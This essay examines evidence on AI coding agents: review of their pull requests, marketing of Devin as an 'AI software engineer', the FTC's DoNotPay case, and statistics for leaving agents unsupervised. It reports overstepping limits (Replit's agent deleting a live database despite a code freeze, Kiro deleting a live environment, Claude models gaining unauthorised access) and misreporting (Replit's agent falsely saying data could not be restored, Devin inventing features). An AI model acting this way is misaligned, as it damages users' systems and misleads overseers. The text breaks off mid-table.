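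In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, a human took some recorded part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones. Agents' changes were slightly more likely to get some kind of review. Duma and colleagues also warn that a maintainer may read a change and merge it without commenting, which their method counts as no review. The 61.4% mostly reflects how lightly many open-source projects review anything, so it is poor evidence that people have stopped checking agents in particular.

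People's behaviour in those reviews differed more. About a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failed check, compared with 1.6% of human comments on people's pull requests. Among pull requests that got any review, people alone reviewed 25.2% of those from people and 8.1% of those from agents.

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards the early 2026 figure for people's own pull requests, about 14%. Reviewers seem to have become more careful as agents became common. But the paper also cites a study in which individual reviewers commented less and approved more as they got used to agents. Both findings may be true if more changes get a review and each review is shallower.

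The human rate of "no review" is 14% in one study and 69% in the other. One study counts only merged changes and the other counts all changes, and they draw on different projects, so the human baseline depends on which study is used.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests. The equivalent figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. If that developer counts as an independent reviewer, independent review is more common for agents' changes than for people's, but if the developer counts as the author, it is less common. This matters for separation of duties because audit rules assume that a change has an author and an approver. A developer who asks an agent for a change and then approves it could satisfy a two-person rule alone. A company could close this gap by treating whoever starts the agent as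 the author, which in some systems means changing one setting.

### Do agents supply evidence that their changes work?

A reviewer who can't check every line can still ask for evidence, such as a test that fails without the change and passes with it. *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) compared the evidence in 1,454 pairs of agent and human pull requests, matched by project, date and approximate size. Agents included tests in 32.5% of their pull requests, compared with 23.7% for people, and linked to the reported issue in 29.7%, compared with 11.6% for people. Dautovi and Wu had expected agents to leave out more evidence than people did.

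Dautovi and Wu also checked whether the evidence fitted the change, so that a change to how two programs communicate, for example, comes with a test of the two together. An AI model judged three questions of this kind, and a fixed rule decided a fourth, whether a change to a unit of code had a corresponding unit test. The AI model rated agents' evidence as complete 16 to 18 percentage points more often. Under the fixed rule, agents led by only 6 points, and that lead was indistinguishable from zero after adjusting for issue links, tests and size. The AI model's ratings partly reflected how well the pull request was presented, and agents write thorough descriptions.

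The instrument then failed its own check. Two people labelled 25 pull requests by hand, and the instrument matched their settled labels in 4% to 60% of cases, depending on the question. Dautovi and Wu had required 80%. The two people hardly agreed with each other either, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.154. So the simple counts of tests are sound, but two careful readers differ on whether a given change has adequate evidence. Reviewers make that judgement every day, and nobody has checked whether they would agree with one another.

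### More changes and different mistakes

The most obvious strain on code review is the volume of changes. Suppose a team makes 50 changes a week and spends half an hour reviewing each. If agents raise that to 500 changes and total review time stays the same, each change gets three minutes. Agents' code may also need more attention. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

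Companies have responded partly by having AI systems review the code. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes RADAR, a system that identifies low-risk changes and replaces their human review with automatic checks, so that people can concentrate on the others. This makes sense if the risk scores are good, since a three-minute review by a tired person adds little. The number of commits might help to set such scores. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, within the same project, an agent's merged pull request with ten times as many commits as another had about six times the odds of needing a repair later.

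AI reviewers also make mistakes. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on patches that looked right but were wrong. On its high-effort setting, Haiku accepted 28 of the wrong patches, but 16 of those reviews described the defect, so a company that read only the verdicts would have missed faults its reviewer had found. The models also rejected correct patches 27 times, but in 24 of these cases the review named a real defect, usually one that was also in the official fix. Older AI reviewers made many unhelpful comments. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), projects merged 45.2% of the pull requests that only an AI system had reviewed and 68.4% of those that only people had reviewed, though projects may have given people the better pull requests to review.

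Agents also strain code review because their mistakes differ from people's. Reviewers treat clumsy code as a warning, because developers who don't understand a problem usually write clumsy code. Agents' code tends to be tidy, and their descriptions of it are fluent, whether or not the code is correct. The removal rates in McConnell's handbook come from defects in code written by people, and no one has published equivalent rates for agents.

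In aviation, DO-178C requires a developer who uses a tool to produce code either to check the output as thoroughly as if a person had written it or to qualify the tool, which means supplying evidence about the tool itself. How rigorous that evidence must be depends on the software's safety level. Developers can already check an agent's code this way, but qualifying the agent would be very hard, because it may write different code each time it gets the same request and its vendor may replace the model within months. Ordinary companies have no such rule, so they can drop the check without putting anything in its place.

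The third strain concerns who is responsible for the code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite research showing that agents' terms of service consistently make the human user legally responsible for it, while developers feel less ownership of it as the agent becomes more autonomous. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), open-source projects' policies generally allow AI assistance but require contributors to disclose it, stay involved and take responsibility for the result.

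Some governance schemes classify agents by the damage they could do. Under the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), a company scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve criteria, such as what it may do, how many systems it reaches and whether its actions can be undone. A single score of 3 puts the agent in the top tier, which calls for controls such as validation by an outside party. An agent that can change a public billing page would be in that tier for that reason alone. Like DO-178C's levels, the tier rises with the possible harm and doesn't depend on how often the agent makes mistakes. Liu and colleagues note that American guidance on managing models in banks excludes agents.

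### A deleted database and a disputed outage

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software businesses, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a "code freeze", meaning that nothing should change. The agent then told him he couldn't restore the data, but he restored it himself.

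The freeze was an instruction, and nothing in the system enforced it. An experienced company would have denied the agent's account access to live data, so a mistaken command would have failed. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation between development and live databases, better rollback, and work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. The first two are standard controls that would also have protected Lemkin from a careless person. He didn't have them because the product was made for people who could now build software without a team, and such controls usually come from a team.

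The second case involves Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which has highly experienced operations staff. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, an AWS coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption the previous December. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let Kiro make changes and it chose to delete the environment and rebuild it. The agent had an engineer's permissions, and that engineer didn't need the second person's approval that AWS would normally have required.

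Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It said the event affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one region. The engineer had broader permissions than expected, and Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them. Afterwards it made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Financial Times had also mentioned a second outage involving another Amazon AI tool, but Amazon denied that it had affected AWS.

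Both accounts can be true, because the outage would not have happened without an engineer with too many permissions and an agent that decided to delete a live environment. Whether the agent made things worse depends on how often engineers with the same permissions delete a live environment on their own, and no one has published that figure.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers working without agents cause one outage in every 20,000 changes to live systems. If agents had made 20,000 such changes by December, we would expect one outage at the human rate, and Amazon's "coincidence" would be a fair description. If agents had made only 1,000, the chance of any outage at that rate would be about 5%, and an outage would be a good reason to suspect the agent. Amazon presumably has logs it could use to count the agents' changes and the outages they caused. Its statement that it had seen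 no evidence of more mistakes is weaker than such a count, because a company that had never counted could truthfully say the same.

In March, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, including a six-hour one that stopped customers from checking out. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), a briefing note for an internal meeting listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a run of incidents and described safeguards for new uses of AI as not yet fully established. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, adds that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting, and that a senior vice president planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Amazon replied that only one incident involved an AI tool, that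 none involved AI-written code, and that it had introduced no new approval rules for engineers who use AI. In the incident that involved an AI tool, an engineer had followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

In a count of outages by cause, that incident would fall under "user error" or "AI" depending on who recorded it. An engineer might have read the same outdated page without any AI tool and made the same mistake. Here too, the useful comparison is between engineers who took advice from the tool and engineers who didn't, over a similar number of changes.

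### Do controls make a personal standard unnecessary?

A company could reply that it needs no competence standard for developers or agents. If every change must pass tests, review and a staged release, and an error budget stops releases when too much goes wrong, then it doesn't matter who wrote the change. For a service that promises 99.9% availability, a 13-hour outage would use up about eighteen months of budget and stop releases, whether a person or an agent caused it. Aviation is the strongest support for this view, since regulators approve software for airliners without licensing the people who write it, and software faults rarely cause crashes.

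The reply is convincing where a machine enforces the controls and failures are quick to notice and easy to undo, as with a slow billing page. It is less convincing for the wrong bills sent to annual customers, because the fault passed every automatic control and only somebody who knew the contract could have caught it. That person is usually a reviewer, so the company still has to judge competence, which it thought it had avoided. A company with no standard for developers has none for reviewers either, and reviewing code that an agent wrote may be harder than writing it.

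The aviation example also depends on the work that goes into its evidence. At Level A, someone independent of the author must check 30 of the 71 objectives, and the maker keeps records linking the code to its requirements. An ordinary company that reviews a change in three minutes can't claim the same confidence just because it also has a review step. Several controls can also miss the same error if they share a source. When one agent writes the code, the test and the description, and a copy of the same model reviews them, a misreading of the request can pass through every stage, as the developer's misreading about annual customers did.

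Controls limit the damage from agents, and for many companies they are a better investment than trying to establish whether an agent is as good as a person. But they don't support a claim that it is, because a low failure rate after all the controls may come from careful reviewers as much as from a careful author.

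## What do claims about "AI software engineers" and "AI employees" rest on?

Companies that sell coding agents make claims about the agent that writes a change, regardless of what reviewers and tests do to the change afterwards, and they often express these claims as a job title. The best-known example is Devin, which the American start-up Cognition launched on 12 March 2024. Devin is one of the five agents in the AIDev comparisons. In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (2024), Scott Wu, Cognition's chief executive, called it "a tireless, skilled teammate" and invited companies to "hire" it.

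The title "AI software engineer" can mean that a product does some of an engineer's tasks, that it scores as well as engineers on a test, or that a company can give it an engineer's responsibilities. Those responsibilities include working out what people want, noticing when a request is a mistake, and dealing with the consequences months later. Doing some of the tasks isn't normally enough to justify the title, since people don't call a calculator an accountant. A buyer who hears "engineer" probably thinks of the responsibilities, but a seller can defend the word by pointing to the tasks.

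### The evidence at launch

Wu's main evidence was a score of 13.86% on SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problems from popular open-source Python projects. Each problem pairs a report filed on GitHub with the code change that resolved it. The AI system gets the report and the code as it stood at the time, and writes its own change. It succeeds only if the project's automated tests then all pass, including at least one that failed before the human fix and passed after it.

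Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) describes a test in which Devin attempted a random quarter of the benchmark's problems, with up to 45 minutes for each, and solved 79 of 570 (13.86%). The best earlier system that had to find the relevant files itself had solved 1.96%, and the best one that received a list of the right files had solved 4.80%. Devin solved about three times that larger share without a list, which was a real advance for AI systems in early 2024.

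Devin's SWE-bench score compares it with other AI systems but doesn't show what level of engineer Devin resembled, because no engineers took the test. People had already solved every problem in it, since SWE-bench includes only problems with an accepted human fix, but nobody recorded how long they took or how many attempts they needed. Nobody could have earned a perfect score from the information given, because one problem required an error message whose exact wording wasn't in the issue report.

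In one task, Devin had to add an option to all the datasets in a project. It failed because it added the option to several but missed two. When Cognition gave Devin the final tests along with the report, its success rate rose to 23% on a sample of 100 problems. The tests had already defined what a correct answer was, and working that out is often a large part of an engineer's job.

Cognition also offered demonstrations. Wu wrote that Devin had done real jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and The Daily Star's *Meet Devin, the AI software engineer* repeated the company's statement that Devin had passed practical engineering interviews at leading AI companies. An interview seems closer to a comparison with humans, since employers use interviews to choose people. But it has the weakness Koopman sees in giving a machine a driving test. An interviewer who watches someone solve a puzzle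 assumes that the candidate can also ask a colleague for help or recognise an impossible request, which may not be true of a machine.

### Thirty tasks from outside testers

Answer.AI, an AI research company, spent a month giving Devin real work and published the results as *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025). Devin failed 14 of 20 tasks, succeeded at three, and had inconclusive results on three. The testers described each task and explained its score, so readers can judge each result for themselves.

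Devin copied data from one online service to another in about an hour, with a few minutes of human attention. It also built a small planet-tracking program for someone who gave all the instructions by phone. The third success was a set of research notes whose code didn't quite work, but the tester counted it because they only wanted the general idea. Devin failed all five tasks that involved changing an existing project.

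Someone also asked Devin to put several applications into one deployment on a hosting service that doesn't allow this. Devin spent more than a day trying and invented features the service didn't have. A competent engineer might have taken a while to discover the limitation, but would have reported it. In another task, a tester worked through Devin's attempts for several hours, gave up, and wrote the feature in about 90 minutes. This was the trial's only direct comparison with a person.

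With only three successes in twenty tasks, the true success rate on similar work could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 36%. The testers were more troubled that they couldn't predict which tasks would succeed, because a manager can work around an employee's known weaknesses.

*Testing Devin* (2024), by an engineer at another AI company, Liquid AI, reports a similar result. Devin fully completed one task in ten and partly completed another, for $212 in credits. The company still kept its subscription. In *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), the same engineer explained that Devin became useful once they expected it to do 30% to 50% of the work and split large jobs into small pieces.

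Both of the engineer's verdicts are reasonable, because Devin had disappointed when handed a whole task but had helped as a tool for part of one. Jia Wu, one of the company's engineering leads, also recalls in the talk *How Forward Deployed Engineering is done at Cognition* (2026) that excitement at the launch quickly gave way to disappointment about Devin's practical usefulness.

### An agent's performance review

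Some sellers go beyond the job title and present the agent as a member of staff. Eighteen months after launching Devin, Cognition published a "performance review" of it, reasoning that any human engineer would have had one by then. Cognition first tried to grade Devin on a competency matrix, the table many companies use to decide whether an engineer is junior or senior. It found this difficult because a human engineer's skills tend to be at a similar level, whereas Devin was senior at understanding a large body of code and junior at carrying out work.

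Employers use job titles to infer abilities that nobody has checked. If a senior engineer can explain how a billing program works, a manager can usually trust them to change it. By Cognition's own description, Devin's strongest ability was a poor guide to its other abilities, so employers could not reliably make the same inference about it.

According to the review, Devin did best on clear tasks that had checkable results and would take a junior engineer four to eight hours. It could not take an ambiguous project from start to finish as a senior engineer could, and it usually did worse when someone changed the requirements midway. People still had to check its tests and reviews.

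As evidence of improvement, Cognition reported that projects merged 67% of Devin's pull requests, up from 34% a year earlier. It also gave customers' results, such as a bank where Devin converted each file in three to four hours and engineers had needed 30 to 40. These results compare Devin with people on speed. The converted files may well have been as accurate as the engineers', since a company can often check a converted file against the old one, but the review gives no error rate for either.

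Independent figures range from Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' 43% to the 70.4% that Amplifying, a site that tracks coding agents, gave for public GitHub projects by October 2026. Cognition's customers choose their own tasks and pay for the product, so a higher figure among them wouldn't be surprising. In Kraishan's data, Devin's merged changes were reverted more often than human ones.

### What Cognition claims now

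In late 2026, Cognition still describes Devin on its home page as the first autonomous software engineer and says it ships working code on its own. On the product's site, *Meet Devin, your team's autonomous software engineer*, Cognition promises that Devin won't stop until a pull request is ready to merge.

Cognition added a managerial role in November. Shao (2026), in *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent*, describes agents that run teams of Devins on projects lasting days or weeks. If asked for an Android version of an iPhone app, a Bot would divide up the work, assign it and keep the two versions consistent. Each Bot joins a company's chat system as a member and contacts people when it needs a decision. Wu told Shao that development was heading toward "self-driving software", though people would still choose the goals.

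A robotaxi company can support the phrase "self-driving" with data on miles driven and crashes. Cognition offered a tenfold rise in use over two weeks among dozens of early customers as evidence for Devin Bots. That figure measures demand, as the number of bookings would for a robotaxi.

Demand for Devin is large. Cognition's *Do it all with Devin* (2026) put annualised revenue at almost $900 million in September, up from $492 million in May, and it passed $1 billion later that month. According to Shao, 14,000 engineers at Citigroup use Devin, and the bank's chief executive credited it with making in-house development more efficient. She also said that Citigroup had cut its spending on technology vendors by 30% by bringing work in-house. Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* reports that Mercedes-Benz cut an eight-month modernisation project to eight days. Large companies are unlikely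 to pay these sums for something useless. But at Citigroup, engineers still choose Devin's tasks, and none of these figures measure how often its changes fail.

The most demanding test comes from the seller, Cognition. Its *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a benchmark in which more than 20 experienced open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The instructions are informal, like a colleague's, and the grading covers requirements that a good engineer would infer from them. For example, if a request mentions a bug in one part of a program and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, the AI system should fix both. A solution that fails an essential requirement scores zero.

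The best of the eight models shown, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, and Cognition's own SWE-2 scored 23.9%. SWE-2 had scored 50.0% on the previous version of the benchmark, which had smaller tasks and less strict grading. Devin combines several companies' models and may do better than SWE-2 alone. Cognition still concluded that software engineering by agents "remains far from solved", because models struggle to infer what users want and to anticipate the long-term effects of a change, and people therefore have to intervene.

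FrontierCode doesn't have a human score either. In 80% of its tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted, so the engineers who wrote those changes might not have got full marks. Without a human score, a reader can't tell whether 45.5% is far below what a typical professional would get or fairly close to it.

| What "software engineer" could mean | Published evidence about Devin | Does it support the title? |
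|---|---|---|
| It does some of an engineer's tasks | Merged changes, customers' results, testers who kept paying | Yes |
| It scores like an engineer on a test | Scores that compare AI systems with one another | Unknown, because no engineers took the tests |
| It can have an engineer's responsibilities | Cognition's descriptions of ambiguous work and human intervention | No |

Other companies' tests, such as OpenAI's GDPval, do include people, so the middle row may be answerable for some models. The bottom row is firmer than most judgements about commercial products because it relies on what the seller has published about its own agent and the models available to it.

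### Engineering hours and a guarantee

Cognition has also tried to measure how much work Devin does. Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026) describes an AI system that reads the record of each Devin session, decides whether the session produced anything useful, and estimates how long a human engineer would have needed. Cognition checked the estimates by asking 126 users how long 258 of their sessions would have taken without Devin. About half of the system's estimates were within a factor of two of the users' answers.

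Cognition describes its reference human more explicitly than most marketing does. The imagined engineer has the skills the task needs and a general knowledge of the code, and gets no credit for work the user had done before asking. These choices lower the estimate. But the system's first estimates were about half the users', so Cognition roughly doubled them. The final hours therefore depend on users' guesses about work they never did, and Cognition notes that users who knew they were talking to the company may have been generous. Even after the correction, the system's total was well below the users' total.

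The guarantee in *AI should earn its keep* (Wu, 2026) is based on these estimates. Cognition converts the hours into money at a standard rate. If the value is less than an eligible enterprise customer has paid, the customer gets usage credits for the difference, up to $10 million.

Few software sellers offer a comparable guarantee, and it gives Cognition a reason to care about results. But Cognition acknowledges that the hours don't account for defects found after merging. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company pays $1 million and merges 4,000 changes worth three hours each. At $100 an hour, that is $1.2 million of work, so the guarantee pays nothing. If 200 of the changes later prove faulty and engineers spend 20 hours repairing each, the repairs cost $400,000. The company has then received $800,000 of value for its $1 million, and the guarantee still pays nothing.

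### The lawyer that nobody had tested

U.S. federal law bans deceptive business practices, and under the substantiation rule an advertiser must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before publishing it. A company can therefore break the rule even if the claim later turns out to be true. The rule doesn't cover vague praise, because no sensible buyer treats it as a statement of fact. "Tireless, skilled teammate" is probably vague enough to be exempt, but a claim that a product performs like a member of a particular occupation is much easier to check.

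The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the rule, applied it to such a statement in its case against DoNotPay, an online subscription service. The FTC's *Complaint*, announced in September 2024, quoted advertisements for "the world's first robot lawyer", which they said could produce "ironclad" demand letters and let people sue anyone at the press of a button. DoNotPay's website quoted the Los Angeles Times, but the quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece in a section of the paper's site for young contributors.

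The complaint compared the advertising with what the service did. When a victim of assault who wanted to sue entered a short phrase describing the incident, the service produced a half-page letter with the phrase, a sum of money and a warning that a court case could be costly. A lawyer would have asked much more, at least to find out whether the deadline for suing had passed. The service also claimed to check a company's website for hundreds of legal violations, but asked only for an email address.

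According to the FTC, DoNotPay had never tested whether the service operated like a human lawyer, and had not employed or retained lawyers to check the quality of its documents. The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, which took effect in January 2025, required it to pay $193,000 and to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023.

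The order also bars DoNotPay from claiming that a product performs a professional service as a professional would unless it has sound evidence when it makes the claim. Qualified people must have gathered and evaluated that evidence objectively, using methods that the profession generally accepts as reliable. DoNotPay must keep any test that contradicts its advertising for five years after the advertisement last appears. The list of professional services includes engineering and computer services as well as legal advice, so the order would apply if DoNotPay advertised a product as performing like a professional programmer.

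The FTC's settlement with DoNotPay binds only that company, for 20 years, but it indicates what the agency might ask of other sellers. The FTC announced the case as part of Operation AI Comply, a group of actions. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles With DoNotPay as Part of AI Enforcement Operation* (2024), the agency had also sued four other AI companies, and had warned businesses in 2023 not to exaggerate what AI products could do.

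### A comparable test for an engineer

The State Bar of California, which licenses lawyers, opened an investigation in November 2021 into whether DoNotPay was practising law without permission. The following January, DoNotPay's chief executive promised to stop using the phrase "robot lawyer", but the company kept using it. In most American states, no comparable body oversees who or what is called a software engineer.

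The licence mattered less to the FTC's argument than it might seem, because DoNotPay had done no testing and the agency never had to decide how good a lawyer the service would need to match. A seller of an "AI engineer" that had also done no testing would be just as exposed. Cognition would be harder to judge because it has published several kinds of test. A regulator would have to decide whether those tests support the title, which would require knowing what kind of engineer the title refers to.

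The DoNotPay order requires evidence that satisfies the profession's own standards. For a legal letter, a regulator could ask several experienced lawyers whether they would have sent it, and expect a fair amount of agreement about missed deadlines or the wrong law. Developers have generally accepted methods for checking whether a program meets its specification, but none for deciding whether its author is competent. In Dautovi and Wu's study, the two labellers hardly agreed on whether a change came with adequate evidence.

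A reasonable equivalent would compare the agent with a stated group of working engineers, such as people with five years' experience who are new to the code. Both would receive the same requests from several companies, in the customers' or colleagues' own words. Some requests would be vague, and a few would be impossible or unwise, like the deployment Answer.AI asked for. Both could ask questions. Reviewers would judge each change without knowing who had written it, and someone would record which accepted changes needed repair over the following months.

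FrontierCode already has several of these parts, including informal requests, larger tasks and graders who know the projects. Having engineers attempt the same tasks would add the missing comparison. This would be expensive, but each task already takes an expert more than 40 hours to build, and a company with $1 billion in annual revenue could probably afford the extra cost. The result would support a claim about a score, but to claim that the agent can have an engineer's responsibilities, a seller would also need the impossible requests and the months of follow-up.

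### When customers can judge for themselves

Sellers can reply that customers don't need any of this because they can try the product and see whether it helps. Wu writes that there is "no good standard" for measuring the value a business gets from AI, and that vendors should supply one. Answer.AI's testers, who had little reason to flatter Cognition, also trusted detailed accounts from people who had shipped products with a tool more than publicity or company valuations.

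The reply holds when the buyer can recognise a failure, sees it soon and bears the consequences. After a month and 20 tasks, Answer.AI decided that Devin wasn't worth using for its work. A bank that converts thousands of old files can run the old and new versions and compare their output. In such cases the buyer can ignore the job title without losing anything.

A trial is much less informative about rare faults. If one change in 200 causes a serious failure, there is about a 90% chance that a trial of 20 changes will contain none (0.995²⁰). Trials also go out of date when the seller changes the model, which can make the results better or worse. The Liquid AI engineer's opinion improved within four months, and trials from two years earlier are a poor basis for judging Devin in late 2026.

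Trials also depend on the buyer's knowledge. DoNotPay's subscribers could see that a letter had arrived, but many couldn't tell whether it was legally sound, which was why they wanted a lawyer. A company without developers is in the same position when it buys an "AI software engineer". It can see that the billing page loads, but it may learn that the bills are wrong only when its customers, who took no part in the trial, complain.

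## What would show that an AI agent can be left unsupervised?

An agent works unsupervised if nobody checks its changes before they take effect, though automatic tests and access limits may still apply. Someone who calls an agent ready for this may mean that it makes errors no more often than a person would, that its worst errors are no worse or more frequent than a person's, or that the expected total loss from its errors is acceptable. An agent can meet any one of these conditions and fail the other two.

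### Error rate and expected loss

Expected loss is the number of tasks multiplied by the error rate and by the cost per error. If some kinds of error cost much more than others, the company has to calculate the loss for each kind and add the results.

Suppose a company's engineers make 2,000 changes a year to its live systems. In this invented example, one change in 20 has an ordinary fault that costs $1,000 to fix, and one in 10,000 destroys customers' data at a cost of $500,000. On average, the ordinary faults cost 2,000 × 0.05 × $1,000 = $100,000 a year, and the severe ones also cost 2,000 × 0.0001 × $500,000 = $100,000 a year.

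| Who makes the changes | Changes a year | Ordinary faults | Severe faults | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 2,000 | 5% | 1 in 10,000 | $200,000 |
| Agent, same amount of work | 2,000 | 3% | 1 in 10,000 | $160,000 |
| Agent, five times the work | 10,000 | 3% | 1 in 10,000 | $800,000 |
| Agent with more severe faults | 2,000 | 3% | 1 in 2,000 | $560,000 |

An agent that makes 10,000 changes has a lower error rate than the engineers and no more severe faults per change, but its errors cost the company four times as much in total because it makes five times as many changes. The extra $600,000 comes with 8,000 extra changes, so the company gains only if those changes are worth more than $75 each on average.

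The agent in the last row also does better than the engineers on ordinary faults, so it would look like an improvement in a short trial, which would probably contain no severe fault. This combination is quite plausible. Engineers at Anthropic write that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

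The same sums give the value of supervision. Suppose a review costs $50 per change and catches 70% of faults of both kinds. For the agent with one severe fault in 10,000 changes, faults cost an average of $80 per change and the review prevents $56 of that, so it barely pays for itself. With one severe fault in 2,000, the review prevents $196. If the agent had no access to customers' data and so could not destroy it, the review would prevent only $21, and the company could reasonably drop it. If these figures leave out customers' losses, the company will drop the review too early. The decision depends mostly on the rate of severe faults, which is the hardest figure to measure.

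### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent completes *n* tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, because any higher rate would make a run without failures even less likely. For large *n*, this bound is very close to 3/*n*.

Completing 100 tasks without a failure shows only that an agent's failure rate is probably below 3%. Showing that it is probably below 1% takes 300 tasks without a failure, and showing that it is probably below 0.1% takes 3,000. With no failures in *n* tasks, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*.

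An agent that makes 500 changes a week would make 300 in a few days. If none failed, that would show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below one in 100. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 would take 3,000 changes without a failure, or six weeks of work, and showing a rate below one in 100,000 would take eleven and a half years.

The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent and resemble the agent's later work, and that somebody notices every failure. If it takes three weeks for anyone to notice a wrong bill, a two-week trial will record no billing errors, however many the agent makes.

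### 275 million miles

The best-known use of this calculation is in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study by Kalra and Paddock of how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, the study used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

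Those miles would give only an upper bound on the death rate. Measuring a rate of that size to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, because the relative margin of error on a count of *k* events is roughly 1.96 ÷ √*k*. At the human rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish self-driving cars' rates of death and injury before the public uses the cars.

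*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety specialists, includes an objection to the size of the fleet. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Waymo's cars had driven almost the RAND distance by June 2026, but they did so as a commercial service.

Testing a safety claim takes far less driving when the event is common. The human benchmark for Waymo's areas is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so about 800,000 miles without one would be enough to show a lower rate. This is why Waymo's record on injuries became convincing long before its record on deaths could be.

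The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Derek Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) quotes a message from Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher, that makes this point. A coding agent's model may be replaced too soon to meet that condition. If the model is replaced after six months, an agent making 500 changes a week will have made 13,000 changes. Even if all of them worked, the company could claim only a failure rate below about one in 4,300 before the new model made the evidence out of date.

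Companies that use the same model could pool their records. A thousand of them would make 13 million changes in six months, enough to show a failure rate below one in 4 million. They would have to define a failure in the same way and report their failures to each other or to the vendor, which few would want to do. They would also have to assume that a change to a hospital's records carries the same risk as a change to a shop's website.

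### Telling 2.34% from 3.68%

Ordinary faults are common enough to compare directly. In the study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, 2.34% of human changes and 3.68% of agent changes later needed a repair. The number of changes needed on each side to detect such a difference is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of finding a difference of this size if it exists. With 0.0234 and 0.0368, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0583 ÷ 0.00018, or about 2,500 changes by people and 2,500 by agents. A team that makes 50 changes a week would need almost a year to make the 2,500 human changes.

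If an agent's changes needed repair more than one and a half times as often as human developers' changes, a test comparing 300 changes from each would detect the difference about one time in six. The rest of the time, a seller could truthfully report "no significant difference from human developers".

A company that wants to remove the supervisor should therefore start by assuming that the agent is worse than its developers by some margin, and look for enough evidence to reject that assumption. If the agent and the developers have the same true repair rate of 2.34%, ruling out a gap of one percentage point with 95% confidence and 80% power takes about 2,800 changes from each. Ruling out a gap of half a point takes about 11,300, because halving the margin quadruples the sample.

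Statistics can't determine what margin is acceptable. For an agent that makes 10,000 changes a year, a fault rate one percentage point higher means 100 more faulty changes. That may be trivial on an internal website but intolerable in a billing program.

### Severe acts that nobody counts in people

Replit's coding agent deleted live data in 2025. Nobody seems to have published how often engineers' changes do the same, so there is no human rate to compare with an agent's.

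A company's own logs may not help much either. Suppose its engineers have made 100,000 changes over the years and its new agent has made 1,000, and neither has ever deleted live data. The engineers' deletion rate is probably below one in 33,000 changes, and the agent's is probably below one in 333. The agent could therefore be a hundred times as likely to delete live data with each change.

AI developers have started to count severe acts by their own models, and the results depend greatly on how they choose to measure exposure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

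Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one per 47,000 transcripts. It later discovered that this search had missed some transcripts, and widened the search to about 481 million. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of these for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The wider search found the same three incidents and a fourth that Anthropic had already found among the missed transcripts.

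| Exposure | Transcripts | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
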